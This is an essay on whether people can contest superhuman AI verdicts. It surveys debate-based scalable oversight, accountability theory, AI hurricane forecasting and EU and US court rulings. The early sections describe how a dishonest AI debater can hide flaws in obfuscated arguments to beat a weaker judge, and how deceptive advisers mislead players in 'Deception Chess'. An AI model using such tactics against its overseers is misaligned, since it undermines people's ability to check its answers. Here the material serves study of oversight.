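The standard example is a 600-digit number that is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. A computer can quickly establish that the number is not prime without finding its factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest claimant says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten intervals, and asserts of each interval that it contains no factor. The critic knows that at least one of these assertions is false but not which. If it challenges a true one,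 it loses. Even if it guesses correctly, the claimant divides that interval into ten more, and it would take about 300 rounds to get down to a single number.

In this case the critic could solve the problem by showing the judge the quick test. The example stands for harder cases, in which the critic has good grounds for thinking an argument is wrong but can't demonstrate them briefly. A trained network's overall impression might be one such ground. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* traces the problem to a difference in length. One AI system may be able to judge another's computation in a short form, while the form a person could judge is too long for any system to write out. Debaters therefore have to explore small parts of the long version, and a small part can be harder to judge than the original question.

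In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) noted that the honest side in the 2018 theorem may need an exponential number of steps, which no real system could carry out. In their version, the honest side can win with a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that a person could judge, and for many questions that argument is far too long.

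### Asking the critic for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps debates short by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then chooses a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The two systems debate that smaller claim in the same way, and continue until a human judges the last one. The prover gains points in proportion to the errors it correctly identifies, and the estimator loses the same number. The prover also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if the estimator agrees with the prover's original claim.

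Suppose that exactly one of the ten intervals in the example contains a factor. The estimator gives each of the ten assertions a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover can't locate the factor either, so the assertion it picks is probably true, and the estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that interval into ten and hides the flaw again, the next estimate is wrong by about 1 point. A prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't locate itself.

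An honest prover can reliably win only if it can correctly judge every smaller claim that its argument could lead to, and if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't produce a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. If a quarter of the favourable studies turned out to be flawed and pointed the other way, the majority would disappear. When someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25 per cent chance of being reversed and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. A claim that needs all ten of its parts to be true is less stable. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of being false, and no two are false together,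 the claim has a 10 per cent chance of being false, so ρ is 10. Three layers of such claims contain 1,000 basic steps, and doubt about a single step can grow a thousandfold by the final claim.

Many mathematical proofs have this second structure, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. The method is therefore better suited to scientific or legal arguments, in which several pieces of evidence support the same point, than to anything like the Riemann proof. The estimator can defeat an unstable argument, right or wrong, by assigning low probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some true claims will fail this way, since false ones will fail too. The estimator's work also increases roughly eightfold with each extra part, so a prover can use only a few parts at a time.

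An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

### Experiments with weaker judges

In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Given randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Then two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels. The honest program argued for the correct digit, and the dishonest one argued for a wrong digit it had named in advance. The judge picked the correct digit over the wrong one on 88.9 per cent of images. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. When the dishonest program could change its digit during the debate, the honest program won only 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. Neither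 program could lie about the pixels it revealed, and Irving and colleagues think debate fails without evidence that the debaters cannot falsify.

Later experiments replaced the hidden image with a hidden story. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text, while Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that they did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael's team attributed the difference to how the debates were set up. Their judges could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate, but could not read any of the story, whereas Parrish's judges could read it for a short time. Michael's judges were right 84 per cent of the time after hearing two human experts debate, and 74 per cent of the time after hearing a single expert, who argued for the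 wrong answer in half the cases.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. The models could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent.

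In all of these experiments the judge lacked information, which a genuine quotation can supply. Someone who doubts a superhuman Go move can see the whole board but lacks ability. Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), with language models in every role. Debate helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters and was only less capable.

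Human judges also have opinions of their own. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to assess claims about Covid-19. People who heard two AI advisers argue were about 10 percentage points more accurate than people who heard only one adviser. Those with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics did. AI judges with human-like personas were more accurate than the human judges (78.5 per cent against 70.1), so people may come to prefer AI judges.

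The "Deception Chess" games, which members of the online forum LessWrong began playing in 2023, come closer to the position of someone who doubts an engine. A weaker player chooses the moves with help from stronger players, some of whom are secretly trying to make that player lose. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player with one honest adviser and two deceptive ones faced the chess program Komodo 12. Everyone could see the whole board, so the advisers had no hidden facts to reveal.

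Lying about tactics is risky in such a game because the honest adviser can show the reply that wins a piece. Lying is safer in a quiet position, where a deceptive adviser can keep defending a move whose only fault is positional because the honest one has no short line to refute it. The player may then judge the advisers by how well their earlier suggestions turned out. That is a sensible way to choose an adviser, but it relies on a track record instead of the reasons for the move. A better test of reasons would use many unconnected positions with one decision in each, so that the player never learned how earlier advice had worked out.

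### Masullo's draft and its AI readers

Mathematicians have already used AI to contest a very long argument, although a person wrote that argument. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft on the Riemann hypothesis on the day Alpöge released his proof. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo at Stanford, had been reading the draft closely for months and that it was looking good so far. Vakil asked readers to check it quickly, formalise it and fill any small gaps. About eight hours later he added a note, which Torres quotes, saying that several people had reported problems they had found using different AI models.

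A report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), summarises the problems that the mathematician John Baez collected. One key calculation might be wrong, and one inference didn't follow. The part meant to derive the final conclusion contained only a placeholder, and the core theorem was neither stated nor proved. Masullo, who had worked on the project for about 12 years, said the draft was not fit to circulate. He knew it contained many errors and had planned to spend about another year on it. Conrad said it was undergoing major revision.

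Readers can confirm some of these objections without trusting the AI that raised them. Anyone can see from the draft that a theorem is missing, and a specialist who knows which calculation to look at can redo it. It is harder to tell how much an error matters. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theory blog, Persiflage (2026) declined to take the AI analyses at face value because ChatGPT often makes serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. The blogger's existing doubts about the proof came from what other people had said about Masullo's earlier claims.

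Almost any draft of this length contains errors. If one page in 20 has a slip, 47 of the 940 pages do. An AI reader would find slips whether or not the main argument works, so a list of them hardly helps to decide whether it does. It would help more to know whether Masullo can repair the steps in question. Readers took only hours to raise their objections, but Masullo may need months to answer them, and someone then has to judge whether the repairs succeed. A debate between AI systems could speed up those replies, but its judge would still need a way to tell whether a plausible repair is correct.

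### Whether the person has contested anything

If one AI system gives a verdict, a second objects, the first replies, and a third decides who is right, a person who only reads the outcome has tested nothing herself. The original proposal already includes this arrangement, at least for training. To save human time, Irving and colleagues would let a model that predicts human judgements decide most of the debates. It is less clear whether a person has tested the verdict when she judges the last step herself.

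There is a good case that she has then contested the verdict. She settles the step that decides the dispute, and she doesn't have to believe the critic to see that 15 is 3 × 5. A defendant still contests a charge when her lawyer is the one who finds the flaw in the evidence. The AI researcher Sam Bowman, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, hopes that every answer people rely on will trace back to a context in which a human fully understood why it was correct. People would then be using the AI as a tool for reaching that understanding and would hardly be deferring to it.

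In a debate between AIs, the systems choose which step of the argument the human judge examines. She can't see most of the argument, so she has to trust that this step decides the matter and that the AI critic had no better objection. If the debate ends in a claim she can't test, such as that White's pawns outweigh the bishops in a chess position, she can only decide which system to believe. She is then like a novice choosing between experts, a problem the philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed.

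Which description fits depends partly on who wins. When the critic wins the debate about primes, the judge has a short series of the claimant's own figures that ends in a false one, and she can check every step without trusting either system. She has refuted the claimant's account of the total but not the total itself, because a second mistake in the other half could have cancelled the first. But suppose the claimant correctly says there are six primes up to 16, and the critic loses by disputing that 13 is prime. The judge learns almost nothing about the total from the fact that 13 is prime. That fact supports the total only if the critic would have found an error had there been one, so she is relying on the critic's ability and its incentive to object.

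How strongly a failed objection supports a verdict therefore depends on how good the critic is at finding errors. If 5 verdicts in 100 are wrong, and the critic exposes 90 per cent of those and never overturns a correct one, a verdict that survives has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong. If the critic shares many of the claimant's blind spots and exposes only 40 per cent, the chance is about 3 per cent. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both sides, so that neither is too strong for the other. But two copies of KataGo would both have rated the trapped ring of stones as safe for most of the game. A separate program, which Wang and colleagues had trained to look for weaknesses, exposed the mistake.

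Irving and colleagues also intended debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Once a system has learned to give answers that would survive a debate, it can answer without one. A person who receives such an answer has no last step to judge and can only trust the training. To contest the answer, she would need someone to hold a debate about her own case, and she may have no right to demand one.

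## Whether answerability requires reasons or only good results

A patient or a loan applicant can demand a debate about her own case only from someone who has a duty to answer her. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes this duty as part of a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or a surgeon, and a forum, such as a parliament or a disciplinary board. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

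Bovens, who studies public administration, wanted a narrow definition of accountability because people were using the word for almost anything good about government. Publishing information doesn't qualify, since no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting people beforehand doesn't either, because an actor gives an account of something already done. His definition also requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. These consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often can't punish anyone but still gets people redress.

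Suppose a hospital operates on a patient because a program recommended it, although the hospital's own doctors disagreed, and the operation leaves her disabled. The hospital is the actor and a medical board is the forum. The program can't be the actor, since it has no obligations and nothing to lose. When the board asks why the hospital operated, it replies that the program is right more often than any doctor. Philosophers disagree about whether that reply answers the board's question.

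Philosophers of moral responsibility use "answerability" in a related sense. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that beliefs and intentions depend on a person's judgement about reasons, so others can ask her to defend them. For Angela Smith, being responsible for an attitude means being open, in principle, to that demand. David Shoemaker thinks this covers too much, because an attitude can belong to someone who has no reasons to offer for it, as when a mother loves a son who has done terrible things. He limits "answerability" to judgements that a person could defend by saying why she preferred one option to another.

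The hospital can answer, in Bovens's sense, for a decision it made on a program's advice, but in Scanlon's and Smith's sense there may be nobody to ask, because no person at the hospital weighed the considerations that favoured surgery.

### The argument that some verdicts are unanswerable

Put together, these ideas suggest the following argument.

1. A verdict is answerable only if someone can give reasons for it to a forum that can assess them.
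2. A forum can assess a reason only if it could discover that the reason is bad.
3. For some superhuman verdicts, nobody can give a reason of that kind.
4. Those verdicts are therefore not answerable, however good they are.

The conclusion follows only if "reason" keeps the same meaning throughout. If a track record counts as a reason for a verdict, the third premise is false, because a board can examine the program's record and find that the manufacturer exaggerated it. If only considerations about the case itself count, the third premise is more plausible, but the first is harder to defend. The hospital would then have to say what about this patient favoured surgery, and many philosophers think a good record should be enough.

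Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that the verdicts are wrong or that nobody should act on them.

### The case for accepting a good record

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the forces on it almost completely, but doctors seldom understand a disease that well. They have prescribed lithium for half a century without being sure why it steadies people's moods. Explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, and a series of clinical trials later showed that the theory was false.

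London wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients gain some benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy.

Contestability could be such a benefit, but it would have to be a large one. Suppose that doctors who give reasons choose wrongly for 100 patients in 1,000, while a program that gives none chooses wrongly for 30. For the doctors to do as well as the program, patients and colleagues who challenge their reasons would have to correct 70 of the 100 mistakes without overturning any correct decisions. Other writers on medical AI reply that a less accurate system may help a patient more if her doctors can interpret its output and use it well.

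In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch describe what London's position could mean for doctors. Once AI systems are more accurate and knowledgeable than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional professional duty to match their verdicts to the systems', even though nobody can follow how the systems work. The hospital that overruled its doctors would then have acted correctly.

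Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, offer a theory of knowledge that supports this kind of trust. They write about computer simulations, which have too many steps for any person to survey, as Tymoczko said of the four-colour proof. They adapt Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

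In Goldman's original version, she doesn't need to know that it is reliable either. Durán and Formanek are stricter, because scientists plainly do worry about whether their methods work. A researcher who calls a simulation reliable must be able to give grounds, and they list four kinds:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- agreement among models built in different ways
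- a history of successes and failures
- the knowledge of experts

They think these differ in strength, and that an expert's opinion by itself is weak.

So even the defenders of good results require some reasons. The hospital has to be able to tell the board why it trusts the program, though not why this patient needed surgery. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* starts from the same theory and states explicitly that people who act on a system's results can't simply assume they are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

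Paul Humphreys, whose account of opacity Durán and Formanek build on, has objected that even if a face-recognition system nearly always picks out the right suspect, one outrageous mistake gives people grounds to stop calling it reliable. That seems too strict, since few doctors or detectives would pass the same test. But one outrageous mistake can be the first sign of a whole class of them, as it was with KataGo and the trapped rings, and a board that looked only at the program's average would miss this.

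### Whether human experts give better reasons

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people demand more of machines than of each other. Loan officers go by first impressions and favour well-dressed applicants over dishevelled ones. People are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. Even a judge who lists the factors behind a sentence can't say how her brain arrived at the weight of each, and appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view that a witness was believable.

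Zerilli and colleagues still want algorithms to come with explanations, but short ones like those people give one another, which mention only what mattered most. An insurer might tell a driver that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if he had done no more than a tenth of his driving at night. An account of the algorithm's inner workings would be longer and help him less.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that answering for a verdict means reporting what caused it. It is a weaker reply to the first premise, which requires only reasons that a forum can assess. A surgeon may be wrong about what led to her decision, but if she tells the board that the tumour was pressing on the spine, another surgeon can look at the scan and disagree. A hospital that has only the program's track record can't give the board a reason it can check in this way.

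In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people may be as opaque as machines but denies that this makes the two equally safe. Human thought developed slowly and works in much the same way in everyone, so people go wrong in familiar ways. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data, and can make kinds of mistakes that no one has seen before. KataGo is again an example, since a strong human player who overlooked a threat to a large group would normally notice it well before the last move. Yet Hill's argument also supports testing. If strange errors are the danger, researchers can search for them, as Wang and colleagues did, without anyone giving reasons for each verdict.

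Zerilli and colleagues concede that stricter standards for machines would probably be justified if AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than human decision-makers. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend higher standards of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation. But a superhuman system may be better partly because it weighs more factors than a person can follow. Its verdicts may then be harder to explain than ordinary ones, in which case the strictest standard would apply to the systems least able to meet it.

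### Why being right may not be enough

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, distinguishes being right from being in charge. Someone may know better than her neighbours what the law should be, and they can agree that she does and still ask what makes her the boss. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, defines the relevant terms. A state is legitimate if the process that produced its laws makes it permissible to issue and enforce them, and it has authority if its commands can create duties. A law could be excellent even if the state that made it met neither condition.

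In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) restates the argument for rule by the wise, which Estlund opposes. On this argument, some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them, and some people are better at recognising those outcomes, so decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people make them. Estlund objects that a procedure has to be justifiable to the people under it in terms they can understand, and that the wise may be unable to give such a justification. Danaher replaces the wise with algorithms and finds the same problem, which he calls the threat of algocracy.

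Suppose a tax authority uses a program to decide whom to investigate. It could tell people only that the program picks out likely tax evaders better than officials can. Danaher thinks this is too little, because an authority that uses force against people it regards as equals must let them examine and criticise the factors behind its choices, though not every detail. He doesn't conclude that governments should do without such programs, which collect more tax and may treat minorities more fairly than officials with unconscious biases. He sees a trade-off, and he doubts that any single remedy, including human review, would solve the problem.

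Joseph Raz's view of authority is more favorable to experts. Roughly, one person has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the first's instructions than by judging for herself. A reliable enough program might have this kind of authority. *Political authority and expertise* quotes a critic of Raz whose slogan is "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable." A pre-emptive reason replaces a person's own weighing of the case. According to this critic, nobody can give someone such a reason without the standing to hold them to account for following it, and having a better record than theirs doesn't provide that standing.

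Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people need explanations to look after themselves. In 2009 Washington, D.C., began using a complex, secret model to rate its schoolteachers and help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find no one to explain why. Vredenburgh compares them to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him. The teachers lacked what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct around them, and getting mistakes corrected.

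A more accurate model would answer only part of this complaint. A teacher would have fewer mistakes to correct, but she still wouldn't know what the school expected of her, so she couldn't work towards a better rating. Vredenburgh claims a right to explanation only against institutions that have power over people who can't reasonably avoid them, and only if the burden of explaining is tolerable. Nobody has such a right against AlphaGo, since a spectator who dislikes a move can ignore it.

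Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives an argument that would apply even to a system that made no mistakes. People who use computers to govern others must do so within known limits and with permission from the community they govern. He argues that they don't really have that permission if citizens can't tell whether they have it. A town might appoint 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keep no record. If one of them ordered a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, she couldn't tell that he was a constable, and Lazar thinks the town would have failed to give him any authority over her.

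He concludes that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, not just to the person they have decided about. If a decision was correct, she may have no complaint, but her fellow citizens can still object that nobody had the right to make it that way. A critic can answer that a government may be legitimate even if ordinary observers cannot know it.

However, Lazar's argument supports only a weaker claim than the first premise. He allows that an authority can often meet its duty by explaining the whole system of decisions, without giving reasons for each one. A tax office could explain who approved its program, what the program may consider and how people can appeal, and still not know why the program chose a particular baker.

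Newer work disagrees about how much of the demand for reasons this leaves. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) follows Lazar in treating opacity as a defect in an authority's legitimacy, but it accepts "credible substitutes" for reasons and doesn't require that anyone be able to dissect every output. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies to Danaher that opacity does damage only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of what decision-makers owe the public, and it doubts that algorithms have such obligations. *No right to an explanation* goes further and argues that people usually have no right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision.

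One recent objection to Vredenburgh applies to human decision-makers too, but it fits superhuman verdicts especially well. An explanation helps someone stand up for herself only if it is true and she can have it checked. Both are possible when the decision-maker applies fixed criteria, such as an income limit. When it has to discover what matters as it goes along, as a Go program does in judging a quiet position, it can meet both demands only by being less accurate. The objection doesn't refute Vredenburgh's claim that people have an interest in such explanations, but if it is right, protecting that interest makes some decisions less accurate.

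The first premise is therefore most convincing where someone uses a verdict to exercise power over other people. Even there, Danaher's and Vredenburgh's arguments support it better than Lazar's does. The premise is weak for verdicts about games or theorems, where people more naturally ask why out of curiosity than because they are owed an answer.

### Assessing reasons with other people's help

The second premise looks hard to deny, since a board that would accept any reason at all isn't assessing reasons. It is less clear that the board has to be able to find the fault itself. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that modern knowledge would be impossible if everyone had to find such faults themselves. He described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom had the skill or the time to do all the work, so each believed the result partly on the others' word. He concluded that it is often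 more rational to defer to experts than to think for oneself.

Similarly, a medical board with no member who understands spinal surgery calls in a spinal surgeon. The second premise still holds if "could discover" means that the forum could find the fault by questioning other people. In Hardwig's laboratory, someone had examined each piece of the evidence, so a patient outsider could have questioned the physicists one by one. Questions about move 37 soon lead to the output of a network, and no colleague can answer questions beyond that point. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, sees this as a general problem. Philosophers who followed Hardwig assumed that scientists depend on colleagues who can answer for their work, which an opaque AI system can't do.

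Goldman took up a harder case in 2001, in which a novice has to choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence that she could use:

- how well each expert argues and deals with the other's objections
- how many other experts agree with each
- what people who assess experts say about them, including their qualifications
- whether either has an interest in the outcome
- their past success

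The board could use all of these to choose between the program and the hospital's doctors, but some are less useful than usual. Goldman warned that agreement among many people is weak evidence when they are not independent, as with the followers of a guru. Programs trained on the same scans may share mistakes, as two of the proof checkers did. Qualifications are also less useful, because the people who would certify a superhuman system are worse at the task than it is.

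Past success is the most promising of Goldman's five kinds of evidence for judging an expert. He argues that a novice can assess it because some statements she can't check at first become easy to check later. A layperson can't follow the calculations behind an eclipse prediction, but she can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day.

Results never show whether many superhuman verdicts were right. If a patient has an operation on a program's advice, nobody will see how she would have done without it. A hospital could randomly assign patients to follow the program's advice or the doctors' and find out which does better on average, but not which was right about her. Similarly, KataGo's wins at Go don't show whether a particular quiet move was good.

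Goldman's methods can thus give a board good grounds for believing the program. But all of them except the exchange of arguments are ways of assessing an adviser, and the board could use them even if the program gave no reasons. They therefore do not show that the board can assess reasons whose faults it could never discover.

### Which superhuman verdicts lack testable reasons

The third premise is true of fewer verdicts than it may seem. The table compares what someone could put before a forum in each of six cases.

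| Verdict | What someone can offer | What the forum could discover |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | A formal proof | Almost any false step |
| A knight's move forces checkmate | The line, with an answer to every reply | A reply that escapes |
| A certain king move keeps a 549-move win | The endgame table | An entry that doesn't fit its neighbours |
| White is slightly better in a quiet chess position | Sample lines and evaluations | An overlooked tactic or a large misjudgement |
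| The shoulder hit was AlphaGo's best move | Sample lines and win rates | An overlooked tactic or a large misjudgement |
| This patient needs surgery | Her records and the program's test results | False data, or tests on the wrong kind of patient |

The premise is false for the Riemann hypothesis, since anyone can give a forum the files and a way to check them. Nobody can yet fully explain why the theorem is true, but a verdict can be answerable without such an explanation. The king move is a stranger case, because someone can defend it against every alternative without being able to state its purpose.

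In the last three cases, the premise is partly true. A forum could find out whether the shoulder hit loses a group of stones, but not whether it is worth a point less than some other move. The medical board could discover that the hospital gave the program another patient's scan, but not that the program gave slightly too much weight to her age. So these verdicts are answerable for gross errors and false data, but not for the final weighing, where a superhuman judge is likely to have its advantage.

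The word "can" in the premise also leaves open when the reasons must be available. Somebody may one day find reasons for a verdict that has none now, as Leko found a method for winning with queen against rook. Mathematicians would welcome such reasons and can wait for them, but a patient who has to decide within weeks cannot use a reason discovered ten years later to question the advice.

Human experts also make judgements that depend on weighing considerations against each other. If the spinal surgeon says that on balance she would operate, she may be unable to defend that weighing any further. But if the board finds that nine out of ten surgeons of similar skill would have refused, it has learned something about her judgement. The base-rate argument implies that the board would learn much less about a superhuman program from the same vote.

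### Disagreements about fact and about value

Evidence could settle much of this dispute. Researchers can measure whether a system is better than people at a task, and whether its errors cluster in unusual cases, as Hill's argument suggests. They can count how often challenges correct mistakes and how often they overturn sound decisions. Whether anyone can find testable reasons for a verdict is also a factual question, though a failed search doesn't prove that there are none.

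Suppose a program is always right about who should have surgery, and everyone knows it. London's case for using it would be overwhelming. Zerilli and colleagues might still want it to give short explanations, but nobody would need them to catch an error. Now suppose a government uses an equally accurate program to decide which parents may keep their children. Many people would still think that a mother who lost her child deserved to hear why. Lazar would add that citizens must be able to tell who gave the program this power and what limits it has. Someone who thinks nothing is missing in the second case disagrees with them about values, and evidence of the program's accuracy can't settle that disagreement.

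Most real choices involve both kinds of question. Suppose researchers found that the doctors choose wrongly for 100 patients in 1,000, and that challenges to their reasons correct 20 of those mistakes and do no harm. The program makes only 30 mistakes, so it would be a fact that insisting on reasons leads to 50 more. Few patients would accept that, since they came to the hospital to get well. In a criminal court, the same number of extra mistakes might be acceptable, because the state is using force against the defendant in the name of everyone else and owes her more than a high probability that she is guilty.

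## What can be held to account when the verdict itself cannot be contested

Patients who follow a program's advice because it makes fewer mistakes than their doctors may have to give up disputing its reasons. They can still ask how often the program has been right, whether the hospital used it properly, who decided to rely on it, and whether anyone should have used it for this question at all. If the four-step argument is right about some verdicts, a forum that wants to hold someone to account for them has to ask questions like these.

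### Scores for hurricane forecasts

A hurricane forecast gives the position of a storm's centre at set times, up to five days ahead. Afterwards, anyone can measure how far each forecast position was from the real one. The average of these distances is the track error, which can be calculated without understanding how the forecaster or model works.

The US National Hurricane Center has used Google DeepMind's AI weather model since 2025. The model learns patterns from large amounts of data instead of solving the equations that govern the atmosphere, as older models do. In WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports scores up to 6 September 2026, shared by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. DeepMind's track forecasts had errors up to 30 per cent smaller than the center's official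 ones at five days. The two were about equally accurate in forecasting storm strength.

The model also did well in single cases. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026 conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. One success like this proves little, but the average over many storms is hard to dismiss. The center also reports the comparison openly. Its review of 2025, quoted in The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes*, found that DeepMind's model had beaten the official track forecasts in the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead.

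A record of accuracy supports only the kind of verdict it covers. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than assuming the historical average. Anyone who trusted it on strength because it was good at tracks would have made a serious mistake. Its developers knew about the problem, and in August 2026 they introduced a correction that cut the error to about a third in tests on the previous year's storms.

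Few other questions suit this kind of scoring as well as where a storm will go. Forecasters make many similar predictions, the outcome is known within days, and everyone agrees on the path the storm took. The forecast also doesn't change that path, whereas a treatment changes the course of an illness.

The number of cases matters most when mistakes are rare and serious. If a system has made no serious mistake in *n* independent cases, the usual statistical test shows only that its rate of such mistakes is probably below 3/*n*. Thirty cases without a serious mistake are compatible with a rate of nearly 10 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases, far more than a system that gives one such verdict a year could collect in a human lifetime.

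### What courts and legislators require of a procedure

If a phone company turns a customer away, she never gets the chance to show that she would have paid her bills, so no score will include her case. She can still ask how the company treated her.

An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The firm told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a person in her position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, mainly so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.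 The firm must provide an explanation even if the calculation is complex. If it believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

A firm could meet part of this standard with a system that nobody understands. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm can find that out for any program by changing the data and running the program again. CK might learn that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for another year. She could then correct a false entry or object that her address should not count. She still couldn't tell whether people who have recently moved leave more bills unpaid.

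The requirement about "principles actually applied" is harder to satisfy. If nobody can state the principles by which a network weighs hundreds of facts, a plausible summary written afterwards would not describe what the firm applied. On a strict reading, the firm would have to use a different model. The judges did not need to settle this, because Dun & Bradstreet's score came from a formula that an expert could ask the firm to disclose.

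Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, gives people a related right. It applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand that the deployer, the organisation that used the system, provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services among the areas concerned.

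It is not entirely clear when people can start to use this right. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended timetable, under which the act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. However, the rules that classify these systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so the most natural reading is that Article 86 is already law but has no systems to apply to until then. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 also exempts systems already in use by that date unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

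An employer that uses an opaque program could easily explain the program's role by telling a candidate that it ranked 400 applicants and that the company interviewed the top 20. The main elements of the decision are harder to state, because the ranking practically was the decision. The article does not specify whether the employer must also explain what lowered the candidate's rank.

Teachers in Houston could not check whether their performance scores had been calculated correctly. Between 2011 and 2015 the school district rated them partly with a program from the software company SAS that compared their students' progress in tests with the state average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes how SAS kept its program secret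 even from the district. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. Each score also depended on the others, so correcting one meant paying to run the analysis again for the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report.

The judge, Stephen Smith, followed an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. They could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and an appeal court overturned the dismissals. Smith decided that the teachers also needed a way to test the evidence against them, and he let their claim of unfair procedure proceed. He rejected their claim that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching for the district to use rationally, because the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools".

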